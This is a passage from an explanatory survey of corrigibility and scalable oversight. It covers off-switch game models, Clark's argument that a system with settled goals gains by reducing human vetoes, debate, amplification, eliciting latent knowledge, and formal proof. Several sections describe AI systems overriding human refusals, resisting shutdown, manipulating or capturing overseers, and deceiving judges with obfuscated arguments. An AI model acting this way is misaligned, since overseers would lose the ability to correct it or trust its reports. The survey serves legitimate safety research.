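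A corrigible system has to accept correction and shutdown, but it doesn't have to obey every order, so it could refuse to cut off the water. That protection is limited, because the mayor could have the system retrained until it obeyed, and a corrigible system would not resist. Critics conclude that research on corrigibility could give would-be tyrants the tool they need. Some also suspect, though this is largely speculative, that training a system to defer absolutely would have unpredictable effects on the rest of its character, since the training treats it as something that cannot be trusted.

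Under one proposal, a system should accept a correction only if its designers would have wanted it, had they been well enough informed. This again relies on hypothetical consent, but the system predicts its designers' wishes instead of the panel's. The main reply is that people want corrigibility because they are unsure whether a system's values and beliefs are sound, and the system has to use those same values and beliefs to judge which corrections are legitimate. If a fault makes it predict that shutting it down will poison the city, it will treat an engineer who tries to do so as a threat, and the safeguard will fail when the engineer most needs it.

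A system may have good enough judgement to resist a tyrant without having good enough judgement to govern. Critics argue that any system capable of the first is capable of the second, so keeping people in charge adds nothing. But refusing a few flagrant orders takes much narrower judgement than making policy. A soldier may recognise that an order to shoot unarmed protesters is wrong without being fit to run a country. People can also test this narrower judgement more easily, because they already agree about many of the cases.

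A system could therefore refuse to take part in serious wrongdoing while never resisting shutdown or retraining. Some developers have published rules roughly like this. Such a system would let engineers repair its faults, and the mayor could not use it for serious wrongdoing without retraining it. But a mayor who controlled the retraining could remove the refusal. People would have to prevent that, for example by requiring the court, the council and the developer all to approve any change to the system's values.

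Critics also object that some shutdowns are themselves harmful. A self-driving car shouldn't stop on a motorway because a child has pressed a button, and a city could not safely lose its entire water system at once. But the child is not in charge of the car, and engineers can design a shutdown that gradually hands the pumps over to human operators. Several defenders of corrigibility see it mainly as a safeguard while systems are being tested, and would not let a city depend on such a system until people had good reason to trust it.

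Much of the remaining dispute is about which failure is more likely and whether people could recover from it. Those who most fear a tyrant controlling an obedient system would rather focus on giving the system good values, and accept that nobody may be able to correct it if those values are wrong. They point out that a failed attempt at corrigibility might be just as hard to repair. Others worry more about faulty values and want to keep the ability to correct the system, even though the wrong people may one day use that ability. Neither side has good evidence about the probabilities, because no one has yet built a system capable enough to test either fear.

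## Mathematical models of deference to a human refusal

A human's refusal can be evidence as well as a binding constraint on a system. If a panel votes against a compound, for example, the compound may be a bad idea for reasons the system has missed. Several mathematical models show when a system that optimizes only for results would do better to accept a refusal than to act against it.

### The off-switch game

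*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a human and a robot that is considering some action. The robot moves first. It can act without asking, for instance after disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can defer, which means announcing the action and waiting while the human either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human. She knows how much the action is worth to her, but the robot is unsure.

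*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells Stuart Russell's example of a robot that could book an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. The robot assigns equal probability to every value from −40 to +60 for what the booking is worth to her. If it books without asking, the expected value is 10. If it asks, there is a 60 percent chance that she wants the hotel, which is then worth 30 on average, and a 40 percent chance that she refuses, which is worth 0. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18, which is 8 higher because Alice prevents the bad bookings.

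Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always judges correctly, deferring is never worse than the other two options. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action might either help or do harm. This holds even if the robot is 99 percent sure the action is good, because the human will stop the action if it is harmful.

The proof assumes that the human's choice is related to the value of the action. A robot has no reason to leave itself exposed to lightning, because lightning could shut it down whether its action was good or bad. If the robot is certain what the action is worth, it gains nothing by asking the human, and it does worse if the human might answer wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give her an off switch.

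### Deferring to a panel that makes mistakes

In the water-supply example, the case for deferring depends on how often the panel is wrong. Suppose the compound is good with probability p, and adding it is worth +10 if good and −10 if bad. The panel is wrong with probability e, whether the compound is good or bad. These figures are illustrative and do not come from any of the papers.

Let p be 0.6. If the system acts alone, the result is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If it defers, the panel approves a good compound with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so the result is worth

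0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

Deferring is better as long as e is below 0.4. The limit falls quickly as the system becomes more confident:

| Probability that the compound is good (p) | Value of acting alone | Value of deferring | Deferring is better if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 − 10e | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 0.01 |

In general, when p is at least 0.5, deferring is better only if e is below 1 − p. Since 1 − p is the chance that the compound is bad, the system should defer only if the panel is less likely to be mistaken than the system. A confident system therefore has little reason to defer to a fallible panel.

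The same limit appears in what the system should believe after a refusal. Suppose the panel errs 20 percent of the time. If the system was 60 percent confident in adding the compound, the refusal should lower its estimate to about 27 percent, and it should stop. If it started at 90 percent, the refusal lowers its estimate only to about 69 percent, so adding the compound still looks better than stopping.

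However, p is the system's own estimate. Suppose the system is 90 percent confident in cases where it is right 60 percent of the time, and the panel again errs 20 percent of the time. The system calculates that acting alone is worth 8 and deferring is worth 7, but the true values are 2 and 4. It therefore overrides the panel and does half as well as it would have by deferring.

The limit on the panel's error rate also depends on how much harm a bad compound would do. If that harm were 50 instead of 10, the limit at 90 percent confidence would rise from 10 percent to about 36 percent, because blocking one bad compound would make up for blocking several good ones. A system that underestimates the possible harm will therefore defer too rarely, even if its probabilities are right.

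Designers can't solve this by making the system unsure of everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much uncertainty makes a robot less useful, because it can no longer tell which actions are worth proposing. The loss grows when the robot has more actions to choose from. They advise designers to represent the real uncertainty accurately, but that accuracy is hard to check in a system that far exceeds its designers' understanding.

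### Information the human lacks

The human in the original game knows everything that matters. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), the human and the AI may each know things that the other doesn't. In the paper's main example, a woman wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the deletion code is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely. The older code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. The newer code is worth +5 on version 2.0 and −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer.

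If the AI always asks, the woman's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. Skipping the question helps, even though the woman reasons perfectly and both of them want the same outcome, because a mistake with the older code does little harm and she cannot tell which code she is being asked to approve.

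Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer without loss to a human who knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. The panel might still know something the system doesn't, such as how much risk the residents would accept, in which case its vote would be useful.

If the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, she can safely make the decision. This result depends on the model's assumption that she draws every correct conclusion from what she is told. The panel could receive all the system's data and still be unable to work out the forecast. Garber and colleagues also construct cases in which giving the human more information, but not all of it, leads the AI to defer less often under the best joint strategy.

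### Obedience and wrong models of what people want

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli et al., 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and infers from them what the human wants. It can follow each order or act on its own estimate of what she wants. The ideal robot always obeys if she always gives the best order. If she makes mistakes, a robot with an accurate model of her does better by disobeying some orders than by obeying them all. When she makes more mistakes, the robot takes longer to learn what she wants, but this advantage eventually becomes larger.

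Disobedience can lead to worse outcomes when the robot's model is wrong. Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models left out some of the features that mattered to the human, and others whose models included irrelevant features. The robots whose models left out features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that followed every order. The robots whose models had extra features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

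The water-supply system might lack a feature of this kind. Suppose it models the panel as caring about deaths and side effects, but not about whether it is wrong to medicate a city on grounds that nobody can examine. If the panel refuses for that reason, the system will treat a moral objection as a mistake about epidemics, and more data about epidemics would not correct the system's error.

Milli and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally and checks, for each one, whether its model would have led it to obey if that order had been the first. With the inference method they recommend, a robot with an adequate model should nearly always obey a first order. If the robot would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves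 when to follow orders, but should err towards obedience until their models are better.

An error in the goal itself can be worse. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines the approach behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns a human's goals by interacting with her. In one of the paper's games, there is a 10 percent chance that a programming error has reversed a sign in the robot's goal. In half of those cases, the robot ignores an order to shut down and causes a loss of 50. Since the human can never gain more than 2, her average result is never positive, whatever orders she gives.

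If programmers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown order, the human can achieve an average of 0.9. But the loss returns if the robot can avoid situations where the order works. Carey argues that people most need an off switch when the system's designers have made a mistake, and that the proof that an uncertain robot will defer assumes they haven't made one.

### Neth's objections

Neth grants, for the sake of argument, that AI systems follow the kind of decision rules these models describe, although nothing in current designs obviously corresponds to them. He argues that even such systems might not defer. The off-switch result resembles a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Good's theorem assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected utility and is certain to update her probabilities by conditionalisation, the standard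 rule.

Both assumptions may fail. A designer might want a system to give extra weight to the worst outcomes, as many people do, but such a system sometimes prefers to avoid evidence because the evidence might be misleading. Exact conditionalisation is also computationally infeasible in complex cases, and a system that knows it may update wrongly can sometimes do better by not looking at the evidence. In either case, the system might have no reason to ask what people want.

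Neth's other objection, that Alice's answer may misrepresent what she wants, applies even if Good's assumptions hold. The robot might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. Neth changes the hotel example so that the booking could be worth anything from −10 to +90. Booking without asking is then worth 40, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the chance of a misleading answer is more than about 1.2 percent, the robot should book without asking. This limit is much lower than the 10 percent in the water-supply illustration, although the robot is 90 percent confident in both cases, because Alice loses 45 on average if she misses a booking she wants and only 5 if she gets one she doesn't want.

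The robot in this example would still accept Alice's answer as information, as long as it could ignore it. Deferring requires being bound by the answer as well as learning it. A system could therefore ask the panel for its view, take the vote seriously as evidence and still add the compound even if the panel voted no.

Neth grants that not deferring seems reasonable for a robot in this position if its initial beliefs are reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to protect people from designers' mistakes about what people value. If deference depends on the robot's initial beliefs about those values, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard. Neth sees a dilemma for anyone trying to prove that an AI system will be safe, since strong assumptions may not fit real systems and weak ones don't prove much.

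His examples do not show how often a real system would refuse to defer, and he acknowledges that it might defer most of the time. But he argues that misleading signals are common and that a single failure could be irreversible.

### The veto as a cost

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers a system that expects to gain nothing from human correction. His argument has four main conditions:

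- The system chooses whatever it expects to achieve its goal most fully.
- Achieving the goal takes time, and the system has to keep running with the same goal until then.
- The goal is "settled", meaning that the system expects human intervention neither to teach it anything about the goal nor to catch its mistakes.
- Human intervention would, on average, make the goal harder to achieve.

Let X be how much the system would achieve if nobody ever intervened, v the probability that somebody does, and L the average loss if they do. The system then expects to achieve

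X − vL.

For example, if X is 100, v is 10 percent and L is 60, the system's expected achievement is 94. Halving the chance of intervention would raise it to 97. The calculation is the same whether the goal is to make steel or to map the stars, so Clark concludes that a human veto lowers expected achievement for nearly any settled goal. He admits that this step follows almost directly from the conditions. The corresponding system in the water-supply illustration is one whose estimate would not change when the panel refused.

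The system may still have no worthwhile way to reduce that loss. Clark compares four responses: complying, becoming indispensable, influencing the overseers, and removing them. Every response except compliance takes effort and may provoke the intervention it is meant to prevent. Removing people would also deprive the system of the electricity, hardware and maintenance they supply. If the overseers rarely intervene, the system has little to gain from doing anything other than complying.

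Clark agrees that a system whose goal is human welfare has no reason to remove the people it serves, but it could still have a reason to keep them from using their veto. Without making any resident ill, it might make the panel dependent on its advice or control what the members learn, so that the panel keeps its right to refuse but never uses it. Clark distinguishes this from earned trust, in which the panel refuses less often because accurate information shows that the system is reliable.

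The goal might include the panel members' loss of autonomy as a harm, but that harm could be tiny compared with the welfare of a whole city. Suppose the panel has ten members and the city has a million residents, all equally well off. Even if manipulation destroyed everything of value in the members' lives, total welfare would fall by only one part in 100,000, and any larger gain from avoiding vetoes would outweigh that loss. For humanity as a whole, Clark assumes about 20,000 overseers among 8.1 billion people, or two to three per million.

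This calculation depends on how the goal measures welfare. It does not apply if the goal forbids manipulation, or if living under a power that nobody can check makes every resident worse off. It also assumes that the system can manipulate the panel without misleading much of the city. If the system expects its overseers to catch errors, it has a reason to keep them independent, and that reason does not weaken as their share of the population shrinks. This brings back the uncertainty that the off-switch game relies on.

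Clark conjectures that training usually produces settled goals, but he concedes that the evidence is contested and partly against him. He gave eight AI models his premises in neutral language, and in most of their answers, six of them derived the incentive to reduce the chance of intervention. This shows that they could follow the argument, but not that they had such a goal. Clark discloses that panels of AI models reviewed the paper over 45 rounds, which he does not present as peer review. Readers can check the basic derivation by hand, but the conjecture about training needs independent evidence.

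### What the models leave out

In the off-switch models, a refusal matters only for its effect on results. The panel's authority and the residents' rights over their own bodies have no weight of their own, although they count as reasons in themselves in many of the moral arguments. A designer could add a penalty for unauthorised action, but the mathematics does not determine how large it should be. At 90 percent confidence and with a panel that errs 20 percent of the time, acting alone has an expected value of 8 and deferring has 7, so a penalty of more than 1 would make deferring the better choice.

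The off-switch game also starts with a robot that already tries to do what is best for the human. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such a robot is an unsolved problem, and proposes a way to modify any goal so that a system accepts shutdown on request. Whether the system keeps people informed enough to know when to ask, and whether the shutdown does harm, still depend on the designers' original goal.

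Most of these models also treat the human's judgement as fixed. A real system could influence the panel's error rate, for example by choosing which tests the members see. The prosecutor does this in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of persuasion. Neth notes that a robot's proposal might also change what Alice wants. If a system could win approval for almost anything, it would not need to disable its off switch. Its behaviour would count as deference in the off-switch game, because it would always ask and never act against the answer.

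Finally, the off-switch game has a single round, and the human is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. More rounds could also help people, because the city could compare the system's forecasts with what happened to estimate the system's reliability and the panel's error rate. In the one-round game, both numbers are given, and the robot rather than the human uses them.

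## How a weaker judge could oversee a stronger system

In the off-switch models, deferring to the panel is worthwhile only if the panel is wrong rarely enough, and the panel's error rate is fixed. Researchers working on scalable oversight try to lower that rate with procedures that help a weaker judge supervise a stronger system. Developers would use most of these procedures in training, where people judge a system's answers and the system is rewarded for the ones they accept. The water-supply panel could also use some of them directly to question a system about a single proposal.

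### Finding an answer and checking it

Most of the procedures rely on the fact that people can often check an answer they could not have found. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) give the example of a backflip, which people can't show a robot how to do but can recognize when the robot does it. They then ask what to do when even checking is too hard. An answer may contain a flaw too subtle for people to notice, and a second system might then have to point it out. Since the criticism may also be flawed, the first system needs a chance to reply.

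Computer scientists draw a similar distinction between classes of problems. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe it is the larger class. Finding the factors of a large number is in NP because anyone who has the factors can check them by multiplying, but the panel's forecast comes with nothing so easy to check.

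### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and one system's gain is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues give the example of a person choosing a holiday. One system suggests Alaska, and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The system defending Alaska points out that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and its opponent replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of argument out of an enormous number of possible ones, and neither system lists everything relevant about both places.

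A dispute over a sum shows how this can save the judge work. Suppose a system predicts 50,000 cases of the disease by adding up its predictions for 1,024 neighbourhoods, and the panel has time to check only one neighbourhood. A second system, the critic, claims that the total is wrong. The system defending the total must then state a subtotal for each half of the list, say 27,000 and 23,000, and the panel checks that these add up to 50,000. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal is wrong too, so the critic picks a half with a wrong subtotal and the procedure repeats. After 10 halvings, the dispute is down to a single neighbourhood, and the panel checks that figure. In all, the panel does 10 additions and checks one prediction. A list of about a million terms would need only 20 halvings.

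Irving and colleagues prove a general result of this kind by replacing the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time. The system defending an answer to question q can win if it has an opening statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁, it has a further statement x₂, and so on, until the judge accepts:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

A judge who hears one statement and no critic can handle the problems in NP. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play gives the right answer to every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. They include all of NP and perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

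Optimal play can require a great deal of computation. The critic in the sum example can find the wrong half of 1,024 terms by adding them up. With 2¹⁰⁰ terms, the debate would still take only 100 halvings, but no computer could do the addition. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. It also assumes that the judge applies a fixed rule correctly, whereas a real panel might misjudge the last neighbourhood. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy. Their hopes for debate rest on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard this as an empirical question, and other researchers have since run experiments on it.

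More recently, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) showed in theory how little the judge might have to read. In its setup, a computation is made of logic gates with two inputs each. One debater writes down the value at every gate, and the other points to a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. For about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to identify the disputed gate and three more for its output and inputs. Those 23 bits are enough to decide the debate, but again only if the debaters are all-powerful.

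Debate lets a panel check an answer without fully understanding it. The panel examines one step itself and infers that the rest is sound because a capable critic found nothing better to attack. That inference fails if the critic is incompetent or has no reason to try. People also judge debates during training to teach the system to answer honestly, and afterwards it may answer without any debate. A panel that received such an answer would be trusting that the training had worked.

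### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. The dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the researchers could counter several of them. One trick was to make an ambiguous statement and later choose the more convenient meaning. In response, the researchers let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater from the moment of the statement. The copy did not know how the debate had gone after that, so it could not tailor its answers.

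The researchers had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a fatal error that neither side can locate. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all necessary, and one is false. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but can say only that each step has a small chance of being the false one. If the judge checks 50 steps at random, she has a 5 percent chance of finding the error. Otherwise, every step she checks is true, just as it would be in a sound argument.

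Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a very large number used in cryptography. A quick test shows that the number has factors, without revealing them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that no factor lies below some value X and that none lies above it. The honest debater knows that the overall claim is false but can't say which half to reject. If it always could, it could repeat the process to find the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, because an honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is so hard that failing to find an error means little. They could not find any such telltale sign in the physics questions.

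Dishonest debaters can build such arguments step by step. They choose a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They argue that the claim supports their answer, then defend the claim in the same way. After many rounds, they either are defending something true or have collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything.

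Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can rely on an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. They believe many important decisions can't be justified in either way. The same may be true of the panel's forecast if it depends on a million steps and an error in any one of them could reverse it.

### Debate with limited computing power

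*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debate protocols that reduce the computation an honest debater needs. The honest debater can win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements stays constant as the task grows. For example, people training a system to write contracts might read the same small number of sentences from each contract, however long it was.

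However, the honest debater must be able to write out the complete argument in steps that people could check given enough time. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument may be far too long for a system to produce, even if the system's own computation is short. Debaters would then have to explore the argument without writing it all out, which brings back the problem of hidden flaws.

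*Prover-estimator debate*, introduced by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, is an attempt to deal with such flaws. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, assigns probabilities to these claims but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then chooses a claim and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim until it reaches one a person can judge.

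A simplified case shows why this helps. Suppose the prover's conclusion needs ten smaller claims to be true, and exactly one is false, but neither system knows which. The estimator says so, and gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover picks one and bets that 90 percent is too low. Nine times out of ten, the claim is true and the prover gains 0.1, the distance between 90 and 100 percent. One time in ten, it is false and the prover loses 0.9. On average, the prover gains

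0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

If all ten claims are true and the estimator gives the same probabilities, the prover gains 0.1 every time. Honest provers therefore gain more than dishonest ones, even though nobody has to find the flaw.

The difference shrinks quickly when debates have several levels. With ten necessary claims at each of five levels, it could fall to about 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so training might need about 100,000 debates to detect dishonesty. The difference shrinks much less when an argument can tolerate some errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. To deny that most studies support the drug, an estimator would have to lower its probability for each favourable study by about a quarter. A difference of a quarter at each of five levels leaves an overall difference of about one in 1,000.

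For this reason, the theorem requires a *stable* argument, in which small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims can't greatly change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues need stability only to guarantee that honest provers win. The protocol rejects a correct argument if it is unstable, but it doesn't reward false ones. The panel might turn down a compound that would have saved lives, because the prover couldn't find a stable argument for it.

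An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability, which a July 2026 revision corrected. The corrected theorem applies to the average over many questions, so it does not guarantee the right verdict on the panel's question. It shows that a good enough estimator exists, but the proof constructs one using the true answers, which nobody would have in practice. It is not known whether ordinary training would find such an estimator. The bound on the computation the estimator needs grows about eightfold with each extra claim at a level. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not know how many real questions have stable arguments, and they leave open how to handle systematic errors by human judges or information that debaters hide in their claims.

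In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, at least one of them truthful. They study a single system that tries to convince a judge of a result that depends on many human judgements. If a few wrong judgements wouldn't change the result, the judge can check a random sample. For instance, if the system misreported more than 5 percent of the judgements, 100 random checks would catch at least one false one more than 99 percent of the time. The full protocols also have to establish that the system asked the right questions and combined the answers correctly. They can't work for every problem, because if one wrong judgement could change the result, the judge would have to check them all.

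All of this work suggests that people can rely on long arguments they can't follow if the conclusion would still hold despite a few errors. A forecast supported by many independent kinds of evidence might meet that condition, but a single chain of a million inferences would not.

### Splitting a question into parts

Amplification divides a question that is too hard for a person into questions she can answer with help. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei use the combined answers to train an AI system. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes one version in which a person answers questions with a model's help, and developers train the model to imitate those answers. The person then works with the improved model on harder questions, and the process repeats.

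Suppose a member of the panel answers a question by asking an assistant five simpler ones. If the assistant has learned to handle each of those by asking five more, and so on for four levels, the answer draws on 625 basic questions. People never see most of them, because the assistant has learned to answer them itself. Christiano and colleagues showed that models trained with amplification could learn complex behaviour in algorithmic tasks, where problems have clear parts. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) notes that amplification is closely related to debate, which also narrows a hard question to a claim that people can easily verify. The main difference is that amplification has no opponent looking for mistakes.

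At best, this method guarantees that the final answer is the one a person would reach with many capable helpers. That requires questions that can be divided into parts people can judge, without mistakes in the parts accumulating. If each of the 625 answers has a 99 percent chance of being right, the errors are independent, and the conclusion needs every answer to be right, then the conclusion will be right only about 0.2 percent of the time. Redundant questions and cross-checks would help, as they do in debate.

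Some questions are hard to split into parts because the knowledge behind the answer does not consist of steps. A doctor who has seen thousands of patients may rightly sense that a patient is seriously ill without being able to break that impression into claims a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably confident of far more answers than they can support with explicit, checkable arguments. The experts' reasons often depend on specialised concepts and on experience of when those concepts work. An AI system that has learned a faint pattern from millions of health records might be in the same position. Dividing the records among a thousand helpers could hide the pattern, since no helper would have enough records to see it.

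Other questions are easy to divide, but the parts are still too hard to answer. In the factoring example, whether a factor lies in a given half of the range is a clear and simple question, but nobody can answer it. Questions about what a city should do may be hard to split for a different reason. Experts could separately estimate the deaths prevented, the side effects and the cost, but someone still has to weigh them together.

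Amplification can give people some understanding, at least near the top of the tree, where the panel can see how the main parts support the conclusion. For the lower parts, people rely on checks during training and trust that the model behaves similarly on work that wasn't checked.

### Getting a system to report what it knows

If people can't turn a system's knowledge into an argument, they might still get the system to report it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem of how to do this in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group. In their example, a system predicts what cameras will show after various actions, and people choose the actions with the best-looking predictions. Some actions might make the footage look good without producing a good outcome.

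Suppose a diamond sits in a vault watched by cameras, and its owner asks the system for a plan to keep it safe. Under one plan, a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the cameras. The system predicts footage that shows a diamond, so the owner approves the plan. But to predict the footage correctly, the system may have had to represent the theft and the photograph internally. The owner wants to train a second component, a *reporter*, to use that internal information to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?"

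She can train the reporter on scenes where people know the answer, but two different kinds of reporter would do equally well. One, the *direct translator*, converts the system's own model of events into terms people understand. The other, which *Prizes for ELK proposals* calls the "human simulator", works out what a person would conclude from the footage. The two give the same answers as long as the footage doesn't fool people. But when the thief uses the photograph, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

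More training data would not by itself solve the problem. Better-informed people could label harder scenes, but some scenes would still fool them. Even if every label were correct, developers could not be certain from the reporter's answers alone which rule produced them. The simulator may also be easier to learn, because it needs only a model of human reasoning, while the translator has to connect the system's concepts to human ones.

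The problem is easy to miss in the water supply example. Suppose the system predicts that hospitals will record almost no cases if the city adds the compound. The compound might prevent the disease, or it might interfere with the standard test so that infected people test negative. If the panel asks whether residents will be healthy, a translator would reveal the false test results if the system's model included them. A simulator would answer yes, because the panel would believe residents were healthy after seeing the hospital records.

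The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for proposed solutions and awarded $70,000 after judging 30 entries. Its *ELK prize results* shows how one promising idea can fail. Developers could reward reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state, because a simulator might give the same answer whenever scenes look alike. But a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the footage. Its answers would then vary as required without revealing what the system knew.

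Researchers have also looked for warning signs inside the system. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the vault example and tries to distinguish predictions in which the diamond stays from predictions in which someone tampers with the cameras. Normally, the system predicts that the screen will show a diamond because it predicts that the diamond will be in the vault. If a different internal process produces the same prediction, people have reason to investigate, even if they don't know what is wrong. This method depends on recognising which differences matter, because a new but harmless situation may also change the process.

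Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people read the reasoning a model writes out, has a related problem because the written reasoning might not reflect what the model knows. The Center's project is also limited to "straightforward" questions, which have an unambiguous answer that the model knows, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. That excludes questions like whether the city ought to accept a risk. If a system reasoned with concepts no human could form, there might be no accurate way to translate its reasoning for people.

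If this worked, the panel would have honest testimony, which is a much better basis for trust than a persuasive argument. But the panel would still be trusting the system, and an honest system can be mistaken.

### Formal proof

Formal proof gives the strongest verification of these methods. A small program checks every step, so the panel doesn't need to know whether the system that wrote the proof is honest, and a flaw can't stay hidden among a million steps as it can in a debate.

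What the checker certifies is that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Suppose the system models an epidemic in which each infected person infects two others. The compound prevents 60 percent of infections among people who drink it, and 90 percent of residents do. Each infected person then infects, on average,

2 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.92

others. Since this is below one, the outbreak shrinks. A checker could confirm a far more complicated version of this calculation. But if each infected person would actually infect three others, the result is 1.38 and the outbreak grows. The proof is equally valid in both cases, and nothing in it shows which number is right for the city.

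The statement may also leave out something people care about. A theorem that the compound stops the epidemic would be true even if the compound damaged people's kidneys. The panel could ask for a second theorem about kidneys, but only if it thought of that risk. Asking for a proof that the compound is "safe" would not solve this, because someone would first have to define "safe" mathematically.

The theory of interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful but untrusted prover, has the same limit. Chen and colleagues explain that the classical results apply to precisely defined computations, whereas nobody can write down how human judgement works. This is a large part of why researchers turned to debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that prover-estimator debate use machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and debate for less precise ones. Mathematical proofs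 are especially ill-suited to debate because one false step can invalidate them.

Formal proof would help the city more with controlling the pumps than with judging the forecast. Engineers could prove that the control software never orders more than a set dose, whatever the system requests. They would still need to test the sensors and valves, but most of the claim is about a program they can specify exactly.

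### Systems that only give advice

People could also limit what a system does instead of checking everything it concludes. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world and answer questions but have no goals of its own to pursue. It would form several theories that fit the data and give each a probability. For example, it might give 70 percent to a theory on which the disease has a 40 percent chance of reaching the city, and 30 percent to one on which the chance is 5 percent. It would then report

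0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.295,

or about 30 percent, where a system that kept only its favourite theory would report 40. Bengio and his colleagues also suggest using such a system to estimate whether another system's proposed action would do harm, and to block the action if the risk was too high.

This design is safe only if the system is really indifferent to what people do with its answers. If it has learned to prefer approval, it could choose its evidence the way the prosecutor chooses his tests. As with the vault, the panel would also have trouble telling a system that reported its honest probabilities from one that reported the probabilities people found most reasonable.

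An adviser like this gives people reasons to trust it more than ways to verify its claims, but they can test whether that trust is justified. If the panel collects enough of its forecasts of around 30 percent, about three in ten should come true. Explicit probabilities also help the panel see when the system is unsure, but not follow the reasoning behind the theories.

Conitzer asks whether an advice-only system would try to obtain more computing power to answer questions better, and whether people would eventually give in to the temptation to let it act. Suppose such a system had warned the city correctly for ten years, and residents had died each time while the panel deliberated. The better its advice had been, the more pressure the city would face to connect it to the pumps.

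## Experiments on how people respond to AI explanations and persuasion

A person eventually has to decide whether to believe what a system produces, whether it debates an opponent, splits a question into parts or only gives advice. Researchers have tested how well people make this decision. In one experiment, people learned ideas they could use from examples of a system's play. In others, people became more likely to accept wrong answers, or changed their political views after a short chat in which some of the system's claims were false.

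### Teaching grandmasters new chess concepts

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in its play that human players didn't have, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik.

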